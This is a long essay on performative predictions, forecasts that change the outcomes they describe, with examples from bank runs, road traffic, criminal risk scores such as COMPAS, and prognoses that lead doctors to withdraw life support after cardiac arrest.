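# Performative effects of predictions: when to reduce them and when only to reveal them

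## What performative effects are and what can be done about them

A prediction is performative when issuing it changes the outcome it is about. A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which can then cause the bank to fail. A forecast that a road will be clear can attract enough drivers to jam it. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have studied such effects for about a century. Computer scientists began studying them in earnest around 2020, because lenders, hospitals and online platforms now act on the output of predictive models and so alter the data used to train the next model. Whoever issues such a prediction can try to remove its influence, disclose the influence without removing it, or put it to use.

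### Merton's bank run

The standard example comes from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* by the sociologist Merton (1948). He imagined a solvent bank in 1932 where some depositors queue to withdraw their money because they have heard that the bank is insolvent. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and within two days the rumour is true. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He added that it sustains a "reign of error", since whoever spread the rumour can afterwards cite the collapse as proof. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-defeating prediction, which changes behaviour so that the predicted event fails to happen.

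Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, broke the bank run into steps. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws, which leads a second depositor to believe the same, and so on, until the withdrawals together make the bank fail. The belief is self-fulfilling only if the bank would have survived had the depositors believed it sound; otherwise, the belief only tracked the facts. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the cause and think the bank was insolvent all along. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this, so their expectation is not a self-fulfilling prophecy by his definition.

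That second requirement is stricter than most writers need, and here a self-fulfilling prediction is any prediction that helps make itself true, whether or not people notice its influence. The requirement is still useful, because explaining a prediction's influence to people corrects the misreading but may not stop them from acting in ways that make the prediction true. A depositor who understands bank runs still has reason to withdraw her money early if she expects others to run.

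### What counts as performative

The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who applied it to utterances such as "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow". Saying this in the right setting makes the bet. As Ortmann recounts in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, Austin then gave up the distinction between such utterances and statements of fact, because stating a fact is also an act and so every utterance does something. He went on to separate the act a speaker performs in speaking (betting, warning, asserting) from the effects the speaker brings about by speaking (alarm, persuasion, offence). A bank run caused by a forecast is one of these effects. No convention makes a bank insolvent when an economist calls it insolvent, so the claim can have that effect only if depositors hear it, believe it and withdraw their money.

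Sociologists later applied the term to economics. Michel Callon argued in 1998 that economics helps to build the markets it describes. In the best-known case, which Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo described in 2003, traders adopted the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, and actual prices moved closer to the formula. Using a model can also push a market away from what the model depicts, and MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, urge students of finance to examine this effect too. The philosopher Uskali Mäki objected that the sociologists misuse Austin's term, because saying "I bet" constitutes a bet, whereas using a formula merely causes prices to change. Ortmann answers that Austin's category of effects allows for the sociologists' usage. By then the term had spread far beyond sociology and philosophy. *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines* (2026) describes a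 review of 3,532 scholarly works with "performativity" in their titles and concedes that the term had come to mean many things.

In the loose sense, a scientific claim is performative if it has any effect on the world, so all science qualifies. In the narrow sense, which is the useful one for predictions, the claim must affect the very thing it describes and change how well the claim fits it. Astronomers' decision to reclassify Pluto was performative only in the loose sense, because it changed textbooks but not Pluto. An economist's claim that a bank is unstable is performative in the narrow sense if it makes the bank unstable. Van Basshuysen adopts nearly the same definition in *Performative Power in Science*, and Marchionni, Zahle and Godman (2024) make a similar distinction in *Reactivity in the human sciences*. They exclude cases where people learn of a finding and only come to understand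 their situation better, because that reaction doesn't affect the finding's accuracy.

Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, gives a reason to speak of fit rather than truth, which is that a theory can move behaviour closer to its prediction without making the prediction true. An older definition required that announcing a prediction decide whether it came true, which excludes every outcome that depends partly on chance. Matthew Kopec proposed in 2011 that the announcement need only change the probability of the predicted event. Lowe thinks even this is too strict, and cites experiments that Marwell and Ames published in 1981. They tested the hypothesis that people will contribute nothing to a shared good. Most groups gave between 40 and 60 percent of their resources, while economics graduate students gave about 20 percent. If training in economics caused the difference,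 the theory moved behaviour closer to its prediction of zero, although that prediction stayed false. Some later studies suggest, however, that more self-interested people choose the subject.

### A road that may jam

When a forecast is a probability, a curve q(p) describes its performative effect, where p is the published probability of an event and q(p) is the event's probability once people have reacted to p. The forecast is self-fulfilling if q rises with p and self-defeating if q falls as p rises.

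Take an invented road into a city. If the traffic office publishes nothing, the road jams tomorrow morning with probability 0.9. If the office publishes a probability p, some of the drivers who could use another route do so, and a higher figure moves more of them. Suppose that a share p of these flexible drivers stays away, and that the road then jams with probability

q(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p.

The office's forecast of 0.9 is correct as long as it stays private. Publishing it lowers the chance of a jam to 0.18. If the office then corrects its published figure to 0.18, drivers come back and the true probability rises to 0.756, so the correction is wrong too. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from cases like this that public economic forecasts must fail. According to van Basshuysen, Morgenstern expected the false forecasts to continue without end.

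On this road, each error is four-fifths the size of the one before, so the corrections converge on 0.5, where q(0.5) = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A prediction that is still correct after people have reacted to it is called self-consistent, or a fixed point. Economists proved in 1954 that at least one exists whenever q is continuous. If drivers had reacted more than one for one, the corrections would have swung back and forth without settling. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents a similar result for machine learning: repeated retraining on data that the previous model has altered converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

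What should the office do? It has four options.

It can withhold the forecast. The forecast then has no influence, and the road jams with probability 0.9. This works only if nobody else can do the calculation, because, as Popper pointed out, others may replicate a private prediction and publish it.

It can endogenise the forecast, which means building the drivers' reaction into the number. It publishes 0.5, and 0.5 is what happens.

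The office can expose the dependence by giving the city the whole curve q(p), or a set of conditional predictions: if a share x of the flexible drivers stays away, the road jams with probability 0.9 − 0.8x. These predictions hold whatever the drivers decide, because they depend on how many cars the road can carry, which no announcement alters. Ortmann makes the same point with the example of a doctor who tells a patient what exercise would do for her health. The advice is true whether or not she follows it, because the link between exercise and health does not depend on her hearing about it. He allows for exceptions where publicity changes the link itself, and the curve is one. It depends on how drivers respond to announcements, and drivers who saw it might start to second-guess one another, so it is safer to give it to the city than to post it on a roadside sign. The city still has to choose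 what to tell drivers.

Finally, the office can steer, publishing 0.9 because that forecast usually keeps the road clear. A forecaster who had never considered drivers' reactions would publish the same number, so an outsider could not tell the two apart. (A forecast of 1 would steer even better, lowering the chance of a jam to 0.1.) Drivers who hear "0.9" every morning and find that the road would have been clear four times in five will presumably stop listening, so the policy may stop working. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, also reports an objection of principle, that scientists who deliberately use a model to bring about an outcome impose their own values on the public while presenting them as neutral expertise.

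| Response | What the office publishes | Chance of a jam | Gap between forecast and outcome | Change from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | nothing | 0.9 | none (private forecast) | none |
| Endogenise | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | −0.4 |
| Expose | the curve, or conditional predictions | depends on what the city and the drivers do | none, if the curve is right | depends on the same choices |
| Steer | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.72 | −0.72 |

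A firm may also steer without any public purpose. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's error after release into two parts. One is its error on the data as they stand under the current model. The other is the change in its error that comes from the shift in the data that the new model causes. In symbols, with D(φ) for the data under the current model φ and D(θ) for the data under the new model θ:

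Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

A company can reduce the total by learning more about its customers, which lowers the first term, or by pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which makes the bracket negative. Both improve the company's accuracy score when accuracy is measured after release.

### Error, influence and harm

Writers who call for "mitigation" of performative effects do not all want to reduce the same thing. Some want to reduce the forecast's error. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) summarises what the philosopher Donal Khosrowi calls the "mitigation view", on which modellers counteract performativity by endogenising it, which means modelling people's responses and adjusting the model accordingly. Van Basshuysen argues that this procedure is a way to control or steer performative effects, and denies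 that it mitigates them.

The road example supports his point about influence. Publishing 0.5 removes all of the forecast's error but still lowers the chance of a jam by 0.4. "Steering" describes this less well, because the office chose 0.5 for its accuracy and did not control where the fixed point lay. So it seems best to use "mitigation" only for measures that reduce the influence or the harm, and to treat correcting a forecast separately.

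The difference is larger for a bank, because there the forecaster can affect the outcome. Van Basshuysen draws the chance of failure as a step, very low until the published forecast passes a tipping point and close to certain after it. If, for illustration, the chance of failure is 0.02 when the published forecast is below 0.5 and 0.95 when it is above, then forecasts of 0.02 and 0.95 are both self-consistent and perfectly accurate. Accuracy therefore gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 0.02, even though a forecast of 0.95 ruins the depositors. For this reason, King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a true prediction, or a long run of them, can still be at fault.

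*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a predictor can match outcomes on average after people have reacted to it, yet have the largest expected error of any model under comparison. For example, suppose an event's probability q(p) always equals the forecast p. Every forecast is then correct on average, but a forecast of 0.5 makes the event a coin toss, while a forecast of 0 or 1 leaves no uncertainty.

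Others want to reduce the influence itself. Van Basshuysen calls a prediction's capacity to move outcomes its performative power, and he traces it to how many people the prediction reaches, whether they accept it and whether it is relevant to them. He measures it by the distance between the curve and the outcome without any prediction. For the road, that distance averages 0.4 across all possible forecasts. If the office halved its audience, so that q(p) = 0.9 − 0.4p, the average would fall to 0.2, and the gap between a forecast of 0.9 and the resulting chance of a jam would shrink from 0.72 to 0.36. Someone who wanted only to reduce influence would count this as a success, even though the chance of a jam after that forecast would triple, from 0.18 to 0.54. Van Basshuysen himself thinks that influence is not a problem in itself, and that the danger lies in poor predictions with great performative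 power. Breaking up that power can even produce larger performative effects, some of them welcome.

The third target is harm. Suppose the drivers who avoid the road turn onto a street beside a school instead. The city can post crossing guards there, which makes the children safer without changing the forecast's accuracy or its effect on the road. An exact forecast of 0.5 does not make the children safer.

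The analysis so far takes the curve as given, but institutions can change it. For example, a government guarantee of deposits takes away much of the reason to join the queue at the bank, whatever anyone predicts. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) makes a similar point in criticizing the computer scientists. It argues that performativity is a permanent condition of applied machine learning, and that the right response is to work continuously with the institutions involved rather than search for an equilibrium. This is a fair criticism of anyone who finds the equilibrium at 0.5 and stops there, but the curve is still useful because a city that wants to change how drivers respond has to know how they respond now.

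Whether to reduce a prediction's influence or only to understand and reveal it must depend partly on what would happen without the prediction. The road would almost certainly jam, while Merton's bank would have had a normal day. It also depends on who is responsible. Van Basshuysen asks scientists to anticipate seriously harmful effects of what they publish, but spreads responsibility for a prediction's power across universities, journals, the press and political institutions. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) places new duties on developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers. Revealing the influence helps only if someone can act on what they see. A city that has the curve can close a lane or choose what to announce. Merton, whose real subject was racial prejudice, doubted that people give up false beliefs when they hear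 the truth, and thought that education alone would change those beliefs very slowly.

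## Criminal risk scores that may cause reoffending

A criminal risk score can change a defendant's future even if the defendant never learns the score. A judge who reads it may choose a harsher sentence, and that sentence may affect what the defendant does after release. This differs from a bank run, in which depositors must hear a forecast and act on it.

Criminal risk scores come from risk assessment tools, formulas that use facts such as age, past convictions and employment to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. Most tools are weighted checklists in which each answer carries points and the total is the score. Officials use them in setting bail, choosing sentences, granting parole and planning supervision. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 US states that used them at sentencing and at least seven more where some counties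 did. The best-known tool is COMPAS, which the company Equivant sells.

### From a high score to a new crime

In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024) argue that these tools may cause some of the crime they predict. In their hypothetical example, police arrest Tyler, an 18-year-old without a criminal record, for possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute. His risk score is high, so the judge rules out probation and gives him the maximum sentence of five years in prison. A cellmate blackmails him, and he joins a gang that offers protection in return for work after his release. Within six months of getting out, he shoots a man dead in a botched robbery. Anyone who checks the score against Tyler's later record will conclude that it was right, although he might never have met the gang if the judge had given him probation.

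The argument depends on the claims that high scores lead judges to imprison people and that prison makes people more likely to reoffend. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen offer a proof of concept and do not claim to have found a real case like Tyler's. They also acknowledge that earlier writers had noticed the danger. Their main addition is that validation does not reveal this effect. Developers validate a tool by comparing its scores with later offences, and in that comparison a score that helped to cause an offence looks as accurate as one that only predicted it.

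A hypothetical defendant has a 30 percent chance of reoffending if he gets probation and a 45 percent chance if he goes to prison. If past courts imprisoned everyone like him, a developer who studies their records will find that 45 percent reoffended and will give him a score of 45 percent. A judge who imprisons anyone with a score above 40 percent will then send him to prison, and the score will be exactly right, because 45 of every 100 such defendants reoffend after prison. The developer cannot tell from these records that only 30 would have reoffended on probation.

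If past courts had used probation instead, his score would have been 30 percent, the judge would have chosen probation, and the score would again have been accurate. Both scores are self-consistent, like the high and low forecasts for the bank, but with the lower one, 15 fewer people per hundred reoffend.

### The Loomis case

In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that placed him at high risk of reoffending, including violently, but it warned against using them to decide on probation or the severity of the sentence. The judge still cited the scores aloud when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision. Loomis received the maximum penalty on two counts, six years in prison and five years of extended supervision.

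Loomis asked for a new hearing, arguing that the use of the scores had violated his right to due process. The trial court refused, explaining that it had used the scores only to corroborate its own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen find this unconvincing because the court did not say what it would have done if the scores had been different. A judge might impose the maximum sentence when the score is high or when there is no score, but a lighter one if a low score makes him doubt his own impression. The sentence then depends on the score, even though removing a high score would not change it.

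In the draft they circulated under the same title, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) wrote that the court had considered the wrong counterfactual. In the published article, they say that both counterfactuals matter, which is more accurate because they settle separate questions. Whether COMPAS made Loomis worse off than he would have been in a court without it depends on what would have happened with no score. If the court's account is true, the high score had no effect on the sentence by this comparison, which van Basshuysen also uses to measure performative power. Whether Loomis had something to gain from challenging how Equivant computed the score depends on what would have happened with a lower one. The court never addressed this second question, which matters most for due process.

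The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016 and allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they also weigh other factors.

### Whether scores change sentences

Judges may be wrong about what influenced them, so comparisons between defendants are better evidence than judges' accounts. Virginia offers a good comparison. In the 1990s its legislature wanted to free prison beds for violent offenders by diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission built a checklist from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders and introduced it statewide in July 2002. It covered people with drug, larceny or fraud convictions and no record of violence, for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, a box was ticked on the judge's cover sheet to recommend an alternative punishment.

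Defendants one point below the cutoff are much like those one point above it except for the recommendation, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff measures the recommendation's effect. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. A separate tool for sex offenders allowed judges to impose longer sentences on those with high scores. Defendants just above a cutoff on that tool were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were 34 percent longer.

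Scores change sentences, but judges kept much of their discretion. They diverted fewer than half of the people the nonviolent tool recommended for diversion. They were also lenient with high-scoring defendants under 23, in keeping with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy. One Virginia judge, asked about risk assessment, compared it to going to psychics. Judges' use of the tool seemed to decline over time.

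Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the tool arrived. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because judges gave less jail and prison time to people with low scores and more to people with high ones. This complicates the story of Tyler, because if prison does make people reoffend, Virginia's tool harmed some defendants and spared others. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen acknowledge in a note that they set aside the lighter sentences that low scores are meant to bring. In the published version of the Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In their simulations, judges who followed the tool strictly would have imprisoned fewer people but given young defendants longer sentences.

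The link was weaker still in Pennsylvania, where Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, studied a tool that advised judges when to order a fuller report on a defendant. Judges resisted it, and it had no significant effect on sentencing. Pruss concludes that states should abolish such instruments because they use scarce resources and do little about mass incarceration. Her argument is almost the reverse of the worry about self-fulfilling scores, which assumes that the scores lead judges to imprison people.

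The Virginia figures also give a sense of scale. Suppose that incarceration raised the probability of reoffending by 15 percentage points, as in the invented example. The missing tick raised the probability of incarceration by 6 points, so it would raise the probability of reoffending by

0.06 × 0.15 = 0.009,

or nine additional reoffenders per thousand defendants just above the cutoff. A tool that judges followed mechanically would have a far larger effect. So would one that they used to choose between probation and five years, as Tyler's judge did.

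### Whether prison increases reoffending

About half of the people who leave US prisons return within three years (Doleac 2023, *Encouraging Desistance from Crime*). Courts try to imprison the people most likely to reoffend, so this figure alone does not show that prison causes crime. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen instead rely on studies that compare otherwise similar defendants who received prison, suspended sentences or community service. They also list plausible ways that prison could lead to crime. It can break up families, damage mental health, make it harder to find work and housing, and bring people into contact with more committed criminals. After release, other people may treat former prisoners as criminals, which can make it harder for them to live differently.

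The largest synthesis modestly supports their view. *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (Petrich, Pratt and colleagues, 2021) pooled 116 studies and found that custody, compared with sanctions such as probation, either has no effect on reoffending or increases it slightly. The College of Policing's summary for British police, *Imprisonment and other custodial sanctions*, notes that the analysis found no conditions in which custody reduced reoffending.

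Many studies of this kind can mislead because a judge may send one of two apparently similar defendants to prison for a reason the researcher cannot see, such as his manner in court or the company he keeps. Researchers can avoid this problem where courts assign cases to judges at random. Some judges imprison more readily than others, so chance decides whether a borderline defendant goes to prison. Loeffler and Nagin, in *The Impact of Incarceration on Recidivism*, report that these stronger designs have changed the estimates for imprisonment after conviction very little. In 2009, Nagin and two co-authors had concluded that such imprisonment had either no effect or a mildly harmful one. Loeffler and Nagin also see growing evidence that detention before trial increases reoffending, and they find that effects differ between institutions and countries.

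Norway is the exception. Manudeep Bhuller and three co-authors used the random assignment of judges there, and reported in 2020 that imprisonment lowered the probability of reoffending within five years by nearly 30 percentage points. A simple comparison of Norwegians who had and had not gone to prison misleadingly suggested the opposite. The reduction in reoffending came from people who had been out of work before their sentence, and prison made them more likely to join programmes that prepared them for jobs. In a system like that, a high score that leads to prison makes the reoffending it predicts less likely.

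Individual results in this field should also be treated with caution. Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, reanalysed eight studies and found significant methodological problems in seven. He estimated that imprisoning somewhat fewer Americans would not change the amount of crime outside prison, though he called this uncertain. This is a net estimate, which offsets the crimes people would commit if they were free against any that prison later causes. There is less evidence on the length of sentences than on the choice between prison and probation. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, an American advocacy group, cites a 2009 review by Nagin and colleagues that found little convincing evidence that reoffending depends on time served.

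Virginia provides the most direct test, because Stevenson and Doleac could examine both links at the same cutoff. They used the jump in incarceration at the cutoff to estimate the effect of incarceration on defendants whose sentences depended on it. Incarceration lowered reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. On this evidence, a score just above the cutoff was slightly self-defeating. However, they measured reoffending from the date of sentencing, so the estimate includes time when defendants were behind bars and could not commit crimes outside. Some defendants may have been more dangerous after release than they would have been on probation, and the estimate could miss this because it includes their time behind bars.

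Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's argument requires only that prison sometimes increases reoffending. The evidence supports this, most clearly for detention before trial, but it does not support a general claim that high scores at sentencing cause crime. A score's effect depends on how judges use it and on how local prisons affect the people held there.

### Explainability-in-context

Someone therefore has to investigate the effect for each tool in the place where courts use it. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen call this requirement explainability-in-context. Researchers on explainable AI usually try to establish how a system computes its output, for example which facts COMPAS takes into account and how much weight each carries. Equivant protects part of this information as a trade secret. Explainability-in-context also requires knowing which records the developers used to build the tool, how judges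 respond to the scores, and how those responses change reoffending.

The records used to build a risk score reflect what earlier judges did. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine judges in the 1950s to 1980s who wrongly believed that men were more likely to reoffend than women and therefore imprisoned men more often. If prison increases reoffending, those men then do reoffend more, and a developer in the 2000s will find that being male predicts reoffending. A risk score that uses this correlation can lead later judges to imprison men more often too.

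Developers have known for decades that these scores can leave out the effect of the sentence on reoffending. John Copas and Peter Marshall said so of the reconviction score they designed for probation officers in 1998. Equivant says that this score strongly influenced COMPAS, but does not say whether COMPAS accounts for the sentence's effect. *Compounding Injustice* (2020) criticizes a sentencing commission for a tool that treated reoffending as unaffected by sentences.

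Khosrowi and van Basshuysen distinguish two kinds of cause of reoffending. Prediction-independent causes have an effect whatever sentence the person receives, while prediction-dependent causes have an effect only through the sentence, which the prediction may influence. In their example of a prediction-dependent cause, blue hair, courts have by chance imprisoned blue-haired defendants unusually often, and prison makes people reoffend. Blue hair has no other effect on reoffending. Membership of a white supremacist terrorist group is their example of a prediction-independent cause, because members return to the group and its crimes whatever the court decides.

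The invented probabilities from earlier show how the fluke gets into a score. Suppose courts imprisoned 80 percent of blue-haired defendants and 20 percent of everyone else.

| Defendants | Sent to prison | Reoffend on probation | Reoffend after prison | Reoffend overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue hair | 80% | 30% | 45% | 42% |
| Other hair | 20% | 30% | 45% | 33% |

A developer who looks only at the last column will add nine percentage points to the predicted risk of people with blue hair. The difference disappears when the developer compares people who received the same sentence, which statisticians call conditioning on imprisonment, but membership of the terrorist group would still predict reoffending. The size of the distortion depends on how much prison raises reoffending. If prison raised it by only 2 points, which is closer to what most reviews find, blue hair would add 1.2 points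 instead of 9.

Conditioning on imprisonment works here because nothing else connects sentences with reoffending. In real courts, other factors do too, and Khosrowi and van Basshuysen call the method crude. Suppose that prison has no effect on reoffending and that half of all defendants owe money to a gang. Of those who owe money, 50 percent reoffend, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Judges know about the debts, but the debts are not in the records. The judges imprison all blue-haired defendants, as well as defendants without blue hair who owe money.

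Among prisoners, 35 percent of those with blue hair then reoffend, compared with 50 percent of the others, so blue hair appears to protect against reoffending. Among defendants with other hair, 50 percent reoffend after prison and 20 percent on probation, so prison appears to increase reoffending when it has no effect. Since no blue-haired defendants received probation, the records contain no evidence of how often they would have reoffended on it. More careful causal methods can correct for recorded facts. To correct for unrecorded facts, researchers need something like Norway's random assignment or Virginia's cutoff. If a court always followed its tool, researchers could compare the two sentences only among defendants near the cutoff.

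Khosrowi and van Basshuysen ultimately want a separate prediction for each possible sentence. The invented defendant would have two risk figures, 30 percent on probation and 45 percent after prison, and ideally others for community service or for terms of different lengths. The judge has some assurance that the risk does not come from the sentence if the figures are close. If they are far apart, she knows that her decision will change the outcome, and the defence can use the gap to argue against prison. Separate predictions also cover the common case in which a trait such as youth affects the risk both directly and through the sentence, so nobody has to sort traits by which kind of effect they have. They know of no existing tool that gives such predictions.

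Measuring the effect of the score itself requires evidence like Virginia's on how scores change sentences, as well as figures on the effect of prison. Even perfect figures would not be enough alone, because prison has the same effect whether the judge chose it because of the score or for some other reason.

The figures also don't show which people prison would turn into reoffenders. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) divides defendants into those who reoffend whatever the judge decides, those who never reoffend, those who reoffend only if detained, and those who reoffend only if released. The two figures in the invented example fit different mixes of these groups. Prison might deter nobody and turn 15 percent of defendants into reoffenders. Or it might deter all 30 percent who would have reoffended on probation and turn a different 45 percent into reoffenders.

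The same division reveals a flaw in a common fairness test, which requires equal release rates across social groups among people who do not reoffend. A tool can pass by recommending detention for people who will reoffend only if detained, because detention leads them to reoffend and so excludes them from the comparison.

### Removing the effect or showing it

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen changed their view on whether a risk score should include the harm that prison does. In the 2023 draft, they wrote that developers must ensure that tools "only predict behaviors that are prediction-independent". Yet they also denied in that draft that explainability-in-context "insist[s] that performative effects need to be mitigated". These statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a developer can remove an effect from a score without preventing it. But following the first would defeat the purpose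 of the second. If the invented defendant's score left out the risk that prison adds, it would be 30 percent, and a judge who saw only that score would not learn that prison raises his risk to 45 percent.

The published article reverses the earlier instruction and says that assessments should distinguish the two kinds of effect and include both. It also says that developers should give judges information about performative effects so that judges can take those effects into account. One remark still reflects the older view, that "we may wish to exclude" such effects from a risk assessment. Separate predictions for each sentence make this exclusion unnecessary, because the judge can see the predicted effect of each one.

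Khosrowi and van Basshuysen also take a firmer line on mitigation in this article. They require explainability-in-context to help mitigate effects that the people concerned would widely agree are harmful, including self-fulfilling predictions of reoffending. Beyond such cases, they describe the demand as neutral about ends, in that it does not settle which performative effects are beneficial or whether courts should tolerate or encourage them. They leave those questions to a wider debate that draws on ethics, law and social theory, including theories of what criminal justice is for.

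Their reason is that some effects are welcome. A low score may keep someone out of a prison that would have made him more dangerous. A high score can also do good if it leads to help. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that Catalan law requires a risk assessment before anyone's final release from prison, and that the tool used there, RisCanvi, follows a model that calls for more intensive rehabilitation at higher risk. If the rehabilitation works, a high score will partly defeat its own prediction by making reoffending less likely, and nobody would want to prevent that. A general rule against performative effects would rule out both benefits.

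Even when prison clearly makes a defendant more likely to reoffend, the choice to impose it depends partly on the judge's theory of punishment. A judge may know that prison will raise a defendant's risk of reoffending from 30 to 45 percent and still choose it, because the defendant cannot rob the public while in prison or because the judge thinks the crime deserves it. A strict retributivist, who holds that a sentence should match the crime and nothing else, would consider neither figure.

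Showing judges the figures will also change sentences, sometimes making them harsher. In a prison system like Norway's, the predicted risk of reoffending might be 45 percent on probation and 30 percent after prison. A judge who saw those figures would have a new reason to imprison people she would otherwise have released. Better prediction cannot settle whether that is a good reason, because that is a question about punishment.

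### A high bar and who has to meet it

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen consider the objection that they demand too much evidence, which could raise companies' costs and risks, keep some tools out of the courts, and deprive defendants of whatever good those tools could have done. They reply that they want neither a moratorium nor a rule that tools must meet the standard before being used. Judges who rely on their own impressions also make predictions that can be self-fulfilling, and their biases are harder to trace than those of a formula. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen do not accept current practice as the benchmark, because tools offer a chance to do better.

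The reply answers the charge that they would ban useful tools, but it does not show that the predictions are feasible. Stevenson and Doleac found that even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending, although scores could still sort many defendants by risk. If one probability per defendant is this uncertain, the difference between two is likely to be even more uncertain. A court could more realistically expect a group estimate with a margin of error, such as the effect of incarceration on defendants near a cutoff. That would be more than judges get now. Virginia's cover sheets gave them a recommendation without any figure for the risk of reoffending.

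The reply also conflicts somewhat with the duties that the article imposes. Developers may release a tool that lacks separate predictions, yet Khosrowi and van Basshuysen would hold them accountable for harm caused by the omission. This is coherent if they mean liability after the fact, as with a manufacturer who may sell a product but must pay for the damage it does. Such liability would still be hard to apply, because a claimant would have to show that the score changed the sentence and that the sentence caused the crime. The Loomis case shows how hard the first is to prove. Courts and lawyers also have a duty to ask for an audit of a tool's performative effects before they use it, and to consider what the separate predictions imply for the defendant.

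The 2024 article assigns these duties to developers and users. In their 2025 paper with Markus Ahlers, Khosrowi and colleagues extend them to regulators and policy-makers. They urge researchers on algorithmic fairness, who have focused on bias and discrimination, to study performative effects as well.

Virginia shows why the wider list is needed. The legislature set a target of diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders, and the sentencing commission chose the cutoff to meet it. Probation officers and prosecutors filled in the worksheets. Prosecutors and defence lawyers could see the results while negotiating pleas, and judges approved the sentences. A developer could tell all of them what incarceration does to people near the cutoff, but could not move the cutoff or improve the prisons.

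## Medical prognoses that decide who is treated

A prognosis of death can lead doctors to stop the treatment that is keeping a patient alive, and the death then appears to confirm the prognosis. This effect is harder to measure than the one in the courts, where researchers can follow defendants on both sides of a cutoff for years. When a patient dies after doctors withdraw life support, nobody can find out whether she would have woken.

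### Life support after cardiac arrest

When the heart stops, the brain loses its blood supply, and resuscitation may come too late to prevent brain damage. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* (Benghanem, Pruvost-Robieux and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 80 percent of resuscitated patients are comatose when they reach intensive care. Doctors keep them on life support while testing their reflexes, recording brain activity and estimating the chance of recovery. Brain injury accounts for about two-thirds of the deaths among these patients, and these deaths usually occur because doctors judged the outlook too poor and withdrew life support.

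Each such death then counts as evidence for the test that led to it. Suppose doctors withdraw life support from 100 patients because a test gave a bad result, and five of them would otherwise have recovered. All 100 die, so the test appears in the hospital's records to have been right every time. The European guidelines on care after resuscitation (Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025*) call this one of the major biases in the field and cite a 2013 review in which 64 of 73 studies of prognostic tests were at risk of it.

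Hospital records alone provide little evidence of how many patients might have recovered. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, studied 2,391 comatose patients treated at a single centre in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 1,431 died in circumstances that left their prospects uncertain. The best possible recovery rate was therefore between 26 percent, if none of those 1,431 could have recovered, and 86 percent, if all of them could have.

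To narrow this range, Elmer and colleagues recruited 38 specialists from several countries. Panels of three or four reviewed each uncertain case by video, with the patient's brain scans and recordings. Each specialist estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 913 cases (64 percent), at least one specialist put the chance at 1 percent or more, and in 227 cases (16 percent) the whole panel did. At least one specialist put it at 10 percent or more in 203 cases, but the whole panel did in only 18.

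The 64 percent figure is easy to misread. If each of those 913 patients had exactly a 1 percent chance of recovery, about nine would have recovered. The median estimate across all cases was below 1 percent. The study's abstract describes all 1,431 patients as having died after withdrawal of life support, although 564 died of organ failure or a second cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included these patients because doctors may have withheld treatments such as dialysis.

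The specialists may also have been wrong. They knew that the patients had died, and they had learned to judge such cases in hospitals where withdrawing treatment hides mistaken prognoses. To test them, Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had in fact recovered, without revealing the outcome. The lowest estimate for any of these patients was a 25 to 50 percent chance of recovery, so the specialists were good at recognising patients who recover. The test could not show whether they were right about the patients they thought had no chance.

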